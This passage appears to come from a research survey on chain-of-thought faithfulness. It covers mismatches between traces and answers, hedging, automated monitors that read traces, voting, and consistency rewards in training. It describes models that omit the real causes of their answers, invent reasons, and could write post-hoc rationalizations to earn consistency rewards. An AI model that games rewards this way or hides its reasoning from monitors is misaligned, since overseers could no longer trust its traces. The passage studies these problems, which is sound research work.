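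Random guessing doesn't fully explain the results. In a related test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal* came later, and 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did. It didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, and gave dates from 1987 to 2013 when asked directly. Independent guesses would have produced a mixture of answers to each question. The wording of the question must have influenced the dates the model used, though perhaps by affecting what it recalled rather than by leading it to decide on "yes" first.

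The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activations before it began to reason. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different types of question. It read the activations at a colon, and the only colon in the printed prompt comes after the topic and before the question, so the probe may have detected a bias toward one answer associated with the topic. This result doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer to a particular question.

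Instruction tuning can't be the only source of the bias, because the base model Llama 3.1 70B had more unfaithful pairs (3.25%) than the tuned Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%). The same was true of hedging in Ling and colleagues' Gemma experiments.

A tendency to answer "unknown" is harder to detect with reversed questions, because answering "unknown" to both versions isn't a contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.04% therefore probably understates how often it is unfaithful. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, it gave at least one "unknown" answer to 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, and the number of unfaithful pairs rose from 2 to 12. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of the responses and found that, with the larger budget, the model was inventing reasons to answer questions it had previously declined.

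Offering "N/A" as an answer reduced the number of unfaithful pairs for four of the five models tested, by 5% to nearly 90%. The new prompt also no longer stated that the question had a clear answer, so the extra option may not explain the whole reduction.

To expose a lean towards "unknown", researchers would need pairs of questions in which only one is truly open. The fertilizer puzzle provides such a pair, since the answer is "True" with all three premises and "Uncertain" without the third. A model with a strong lean might argue for "Uncertain" both times, overlooking the third premise to suit its answer, much as Gemini changed a page count. Its reasoning would match its answer in both cases, so a trace that ends in a failed search for a proof is not conclusive evidence that the failed search caused the hedge.

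### Does the trace have to explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues hold that chain-of-thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider a trace faithful only if it names the causes of the answer, reasons soundly, and contains statements that affect the answer. To test the last condition, they ask whether the answer would stay the same if a statement were replaced with its negation. A label of "Uncertain" after "*r* holds in every case" suggests that the trace fails this condition, but only a test with the edited trace would confirm it.

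They value chain-of-thought as a means of communication and don't want people to stop using it, but they object to treating it as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought also present it as a way to interpret models.

Rao and colleagues instead call Claude's traces "faithful and correct" when the final labels are wrong, and attribute this kind of mismatch to a failure of output, not of explanation. They consider this the reverse of what Turpin and colleagues found, where the explanation was at fault. But their program proved only that the steps were correct. Even if Claude did compute "True" through those steps, they don't explain why it answered "False", so the trace is at best incomplete.

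*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that critics too often treat incomplete reasoning traces as unfaithful. The paper studies a common test in which the prompt contains a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the test counts its trace as unfaithful. The three small models in the study failed this test at least 80% of the time.

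The researchers then separated two routes by which the hint could change the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace written without the hint, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with it, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

effect through the trace = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

For the professor hint, the effect through the trace was above zero for every model and test, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The models left out a cause of their answers, but the reasoning they wrote still helped produce those answers. Some of this effect may be copying, because a trace can contain the hinted answer. Researchers could use the same method to test whether an "Unknown" option changes the reasoning or affects the label directly, by adding the option to the question but giving the model a trace it wrote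 when the option was absent.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one mention of the professor reached about 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More attempts barely raised the chance for subtler hints. This supports their view only modestly, because a user normally sees one trace and can't tell whether 15 others would have mentioned the hint.

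In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects to the wider conclusions people draw from such tests. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, nostalgebraist argues that other methods of explaining models have similar problems with faithfulness and produce less expressive explanations.

### Useful without being complete

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace can be valuable for monitoring without representing the whole reasoning process. They want automated monitors to read traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and a phrase like "Let's hack" can provide such a sign even if the trace omits much else.

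They give two reasons to expect useful traces. Models tend to think out loud, though training could weaken this tendency. On hard enough tasks they also must, because the standard design of language models limits how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing something down. The text then serves as working memory. This argument applies to the steps and not to the label, so a model could need its trace to work out *r* and still choose "Uncertain" for some other reason.

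Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, provide a test of the working-memory argument. They trained small models on arithmetic word problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The models learned to write irrelevant traces and still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. At 15 operations, their accuracy was 20%, barely above the roughly 15% they could get by always answering zero. Models trained on proper traces scored 98.8%.

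A helpful trace may still be an invalid derivation. Even with proper training, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid traces. When the researchers scrambled 10% of the text in the training traces, none of the resulting traces passed their checker, but accuracy hardly changed. But the checker is strict, and a lightly scrambled trace may still contain most of the numbers the model needs. Puduppully and colleagues rightly note that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

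For someone who wants to predict a model's behavior, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer some encouragement. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

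(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, explanations that raise accuracy from 80% to 86% provide 30% of the possible improvement. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces instead of explanations.

Most of this benefit doesn't seem to depend on a model's special knowledge of itself. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. Each explanation could match its own decision perfectly, so the problem appears only when the model is asked the second question.

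Auditing a model's reasoning is hard even with a full trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, its verdicts were right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A monitor can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the converse point that a trace can help a monitor without faithfully explaining the answer.

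Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. That is sound advice for most mismatches, because a trace that contradicts the answer is a good reason to distrust it, even though agreement is only a weak reason for trust. But if a reader can check the steps, as in the Novel Operator Test, they can do so and ignore the label.

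### Is a hedge a sign of real doubt?

For about 80% of the 12 pairs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful with the large thinking budget, the version with the small budget answered "unknown" at least once. Those hedges apparently reflected real gaps in its knowledge, which the model filled with made-up claims when it thought for longer. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to treat every hedge as a fault.

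Doubt can also disappear before it reaches the user. In the test with the two films, Claude expressed uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its thinking drafts and in none of its final replies. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a company's summary of a trace may also remove hedging and backtracking, though they didn't test this.

A hedged label is hard to interpret without the reasoning behind it. If the trace contains a complete proof, the reader should check the proof and, if it is valid, overrule the label. If the trace describes a failed search for a proof, the hedge may reflect real doubt, but the question could still have a definite answer. A trace supports "Uncertain" more strongly if it describes two situations that satisfy the premises, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. For the fertilizer puzzle without its third premise, relics could be artifacts and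 fertilizers could contain phosphorus. Alternatively, dogs could bark, relics could not be artifacts, and fertilizers could contain no phosphorus. Anyone can check these situations against the premises, and if both satisfy them, "Uncertain" is correct whether or not the model used them to reach its answer.

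## What makes the answer follow from the reasoning?

Better prompts, voting, a second reading of the reasoning trace and extra training rewards can all reduce mismatches. The easiest method, a prompt that makes the model write out every step, eliminated them in one experiment, but it only suits problems whose steps are known in advance. Training rewards apply more widely, but a model can earn them by writing reasoning to fit its answer.

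### Writing out every step

Rao and colleagues tried a prompt they call explicit truth-table tracing. At each step of a logic problem, the model has to name the step, find the matching row of the operator's truth table and write down the result before it continues. For the BLIF problem described earlier, it would write that True and False give True, and then that True and True give False.

On 300 seven-step problems, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's errors from 34 to none. With only 300 problems, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. It added about 140 tokens per response, on top of roughly 340.

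The prompt probably helps in more than one way. On two-step problems with the operator TARN, GPT-4o normally replied in about five tokens and got 36% right. Tracing raised its accuracy by 62 percentage points, presumably because it made the model work through the problem. That explanation doesn't fit Claude, which was already writing full chains at seven steps. Tracing may have helped Claude by restating each result, so that the final value was already written out when the model produced its label. But the new prompt also put the answer last, and that change alone would have been enough if Claude had been guessing before it reasoned.

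To write a tracing prompt, someone has to know the steps. This would be easy for the fertilizer puzzle, where the prompt could have the model take each case in turn and name the premise it uses. In a longer deduction puzzle, the hard part is finding which facts to combine, and a tracing prompt doesn't help with that. The model also has no table to consult when it has to judge whether a clinical trial provides enough evidence.

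### Voting over several traces

Another approach is to sample several traces for the same question and take the most common answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested this on the 1,000 PubMedQA questions, with the abstracts supplied. They compared a direct answer, one chain-of-thought and a vote over five chains, using Google's Gemma models and versions trained on medical data:

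| Model | Direct answer | One chain-of-thought | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 74.7% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.1% | 56.2% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 60.0% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 60.3% | 64.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 58.5% | 58.6% | 63.1% |

Voting did better than a single chain for four of the five models, though some of the gains are within the margin of error (±2.9 points). It costs about 15 times as much as a direct answer, but the five chains can run in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait much longer.

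Missed "maybe" answers can't fully explain why MedGemma 4B's accuracy fell by 16.9 points to 56.2%, because "maybe" is correct for only 11% of the questions. At least about six of those points must come from questions whose answer is "yes" or "no". The model may have hedged on them, but the results tables don't report the labels separately. Failure to extract an answer is also an unlikely cause, since it affected only 0.5% to 2% of responses. That range is an average over several tests, though, and the rate on this one could be higher.

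Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that the model's reasoning was highly variable and that voting filtered out the bad chains, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If five independent chains are each right 56.2% of the time on average, a vote can reach at most about 67% accuracy when the wrong chains agree with each other, and about 72% when they split evenly between the two wrong labels. The chains in the vote were therefore probably more accurate than the single chain. They used a higher temperature (0.7 instead of 0.2), but the researchers didn't test whether that mattered.

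Another of their experiments started with the same prompt and temperature as the single-chain run, but asked the model to continue only if its reasoning was shorter than about 128 tokens. MedGemma 4B scored 75.2%, compared with 56.2% in the single-chain run. Unless the errors were concentrated in very short responses, something probably went wrong in the single-chain run. The recovery from 56.2% to 74.3% is therefore weak evidence that voting helps, and the smaller gains of the Gemma models are a better guide.

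Majority voting makes a hedge less common if the model hedges on fewer than half of its draws, and more common if it hedges on more than half. With five draws, a 40% chance of hedging on each draw becomes a 32% chance that the majority hedges, while an 80% chance becomes 94%. Many of the hedges on logic puzzles recurred on every rerun, so voting would not remove them.

Gemma-3 27B's results without the abstracts fit this pattern. It scored 21.2% with direct answers, 18.1% with one chain and 22.3% with voting, all well below the score for always answering "no". Scores that low suggest frequent hedging, which voting barely changed. Making the model reason for at least 1,024 tokens raised its score to 42.1%. But when the abstracts were available, the same requirement lowered its score to 61.3%, compared with 70.1% for voting, so longer reasoning doesn't always help.

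Voting also does not repair the individual traces. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) raises the concern that each trace in a vote may be unfaithful. A user who sees one of the traces that produced the winning answer may still find that its reasoning contradicts that answer.

### Asking for the answer and the confidence separately

If a model uses "unknown" to express doubt, a simple fix is to remove that option and ask for a definite answer and a confidence level. The user can then decide how much confidence is enough. This is better than leaving the decision to the model, because the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the user can usually judge better.

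Removing the option to hedge should also raise accuracy scores, though partly because most tests count a hedge as an error. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, did the opposite. They added an "I'm not sure" option to several tests of visual reasoning and told models to choose it when unsure. Scores tended to fall, most sharply when the prompt also contained misleading text.

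Agreement between votes can measure confidence. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula checked this on 7,200 four-option questions. All five chains agreed in 15.3% of cases where the winning answer was right, but in only 0.7% where it was wrong. If half of a model's answers are right, a unanimous one would be right about 96% of the time. This works only if the hedged label isn't among the options, because five votes for "unknown" would otherwise look like certainty.

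But then the model can no longer mark questions that really are open. On JustLogic, for example, a model without that option couldn't score above 65.1%. Low confidence is a poor substitute. If the fertilizer puzzle lacked its third premise, a model that understood that the premises leave *r* open would have to pick "True" or "False" with 50% confidence, and so would a model that had lost track of the argument.

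A better design would have the model report whether the premises settle the question, which way, and how confident it is in each answer. But changing the options can help only when the model has found the answer but not given it. A model that has missed a proof will still answer that the premises don't settle the question. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separate entailment questions about FOLIO problems, many of the wrong hedges remained.

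### Taking the answer from the trace

In a second call, a model can read the finished trace and report the trace's conclusion, which then replaces the original label. Rao and colleagues' rereading experiment suggests that this would work on their logic problems, since both Claude and GPT-4o recovered nearly every correct value. The call takes little compute because the model reads a few hundred tokens and writes one word. However, they tried it only on responses with wrong labels, so they don't know how often it would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

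That risk is serious when the reasoning is wrong more often than the answer. *CORA* found that, in image models trained by reinforcement learning, when the two disagreed, the final answer was more often correct than the one the reasoning implied. Replacing the label with the implied answer would have made those models less accurate. For such models, the second call is more useful for flagging responses that someone should check because it disagrees with the label.

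### Rewarding consistency during training

Developers can also change the training that makes answers drift away from reasoning. Chen and colleagues designed GRPO-CARE, a version of GRPO with a bonus for consistency. It works in these steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program scores the answers.
2. The program keeps the responses that score at least as well as the group average.
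3. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the question and each remaining trace, and calculates how likely the response's answer is. Every ten training steps, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current model.
4. Responses whose likelihood is about average or better, compared with the others that remain, get a bonus of half a point.

Of the four responses to the fertilizer puzzle from the discussion of GRPO, A and B both answered "True", A after sound reasoning and B after faulty reasoning. If the copy gives "True" a probability of 0.9 after A's trace and 0.5 after B's, only A gets the bonus. A's advantage rises from 1 to 1.35, and B's falls from 1 to 0.58. Response C, which reasoned soundly but answered "Uncertain", never reaches the third step. Its advantage is −0.96, so training still discourages its good reasoning almost as much as before.

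The table compares GRPO-CARE with some alternatives on the team's video test:

| Training method | Consistency | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, new settings and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 57.9% | 52.3% | 46.7% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 70.0% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| GRPO-CARE | 82.4% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| Reward if the copy answers correctly from the trace | 86.4% | 55.2% | 49.4% |

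Consistency rose by 24.5 points, but about half of that gain came from GRPO-CARE also dropping the KL penalty. In the last method, the copy wrote its own answer after reading the trace. This produced the highest consistency, but the randomness of the copy's answers made training less stable and lowered accuracy.

Huang and colleagues instead turn their option-shuffling test into a reward. Their method, ACRE, compares the two answers the model gives from the same trace, before and after the shuffle, and adds a bonus to the usual reward:

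| The two answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Same, and right | 1 |
| Different, and one is right | 0.9 |
| Same, and wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, and both wrong | 0 |

The penalty for inconsistency in the second row is surprisingly mild, since a right answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1 points. But under the same row, a response with sound reasoning and a wrong label can still earn 0.9 if the model picks the right option the second time.

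Compared with standard GRPO, ACRE raised consistency by 3.1 points to 82.8% on MMVU and by 6.2 points to 87.5% on MathVista. The MMVU score is barely above the model's level before reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video tests and 1.5 points on mathematics with images. The researchers chose the bonus values by comparing results on MMVU itself, which probably inflates the method's results on that test, though even the worst setting beat standard GRPO. Training with ACRE took 24% more computing time.

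Wu and colleagues used the simplest reward. Their model, which judges computer actions, earns a small reward if the balance of approving and disapproving words in its reasoning matches its verdict. Consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, leaving about three mismatches, while accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of six answers. But they measured consistency with the same word count they used for the reward, so the model may have learned mainly to choose matching words.

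### Consistency rewards in 2026

Two newer methods try to give a more reliable signal. *CORA* trains a small classifier on about 72,000 examples labelled by GPT-5 to estimate whether a trace supports its answer. It uses that estimate as a reward and calculates separate advantages for consistency and correctness so that neither dominates.

The researchers compared training with a consistency reward to standard GRPO, using four models on five tests. Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons and rose in three. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 16.3% to 3.4% on one set of visual puzzles. For the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, it stayed at almost 100% on the same puzzles. A consistency reward probably helps little if a model rarely writes meaningful reasoning.

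Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) present the other method, Rita, in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*. Their models look at a photo, work out which object would serve a person's purpose and draw a box around it. For example, someone rinsing dishes might need something to hold soapy water, so the right object would be a bucket. When the researchers trained an earlier system with a reward only for the box, 15.8% of the boxes it newly got right came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before that training.

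Rita first measures support, the average probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer after reading its own trace. This support earns a reward directly, and so does the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third reward links the two:

consistency reward = (overlap − 0.1) × support.

With a support of 0.8, a box with an overlap of 0.9 gains 0.64 and a complete miss loses 0.08. Rita therefore gives a large reward when both the reasoning trace and the box are right, but only a small penalty when a good trace is followed by a miss.

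Support should be measured using the correct answer, because rewarding a model's confidence in its own answer would also reward confident mistakes. Sun and colleagues cite a finding that, once a model has reasoned, the probability it assigns to its own answer mainly reflects whether the answer agrees with the trace, not whether it is right. Compared with ordinary supervised training, Rita raised the share of correct boxes by 2.1 to 10.2 points, depending on the model and test.

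### Could a model earn the reward by rationalizing?

A model could choose "True" from memory and then write a trace that ends "so the answer is True". The response would be consistent, and the copy in GRPO-CARE would assign the answer a very high likelihood. Chen and colleagues cap the likelihood at 0.95 to discourage artificially high values, but an empty argument that states the answer could still reach the cap. The trace would only have to name the right option in words instead of by letter under ACRE, or contain enough approving words under Wu and colleagues' reward.

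Training may even favor changing the reasoning to fit the answer, since this loses no reward, whereas changing a right answer to fit bad reasoning loses the reward for accuracy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model given only the text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterward. If the reward does produce such justifications, readers also lose the visible contradiction that would have warned them of a problem.

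Some researchers who use these rewards acknowledge the limitation. Zhao and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness" but explain that it covers only whether the trace and the answer agree. They found that rewarding this agreement restored it, but training risked collapsing into shortcuts when they also included misleading examples to make the model more robust. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) states that its reward for consistent, well-supported traces doesn't show how the model computed its answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the same point about its own consistency checks.

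The papers on GRPO-CARE, ACRE and OS-Oracle don't test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, since none of them edits a trace to see whether the answer changes. ACRE comes closest, but it changes the answer options and keeps the reasoning the same. The main results for *CORA* also measure only accuracy and agreement.

The accuracy gains are some evidence that the rewards change more than the wording of the reasoning. GRPO-CARE was about two points more accurate than GRPO without the KL penalty, which would be surprising if the bonus had only taught the model to justify answers it already had. But the bonus could have improved training in other ways, and two points is a small difference.

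*RFEval* (2026) describes a more suitable test. It counts a model as faithful on a question only if its reasoning and answer are consistent and a change to the reasoning affects what follows. Researchers could apply this test to two copies of a model, one trained with a consistency reward and one without. If the reward improved only consistency, it would have made the answers match the reasoning more often without making them depend on it.

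Pres and colleagues propose including such a check in training, to test whether a model's behavior on a related question matches what its reasoning implies. Suppose a model's stated reasoning is that *r* follows because both cases lead to it. If the third premise is removed, the second case no longer leads to *r*, so the model should change its answer to "Uncertain". A model that answered "True" from memory would probably fail this check, even if its original reasoning matched its answer.
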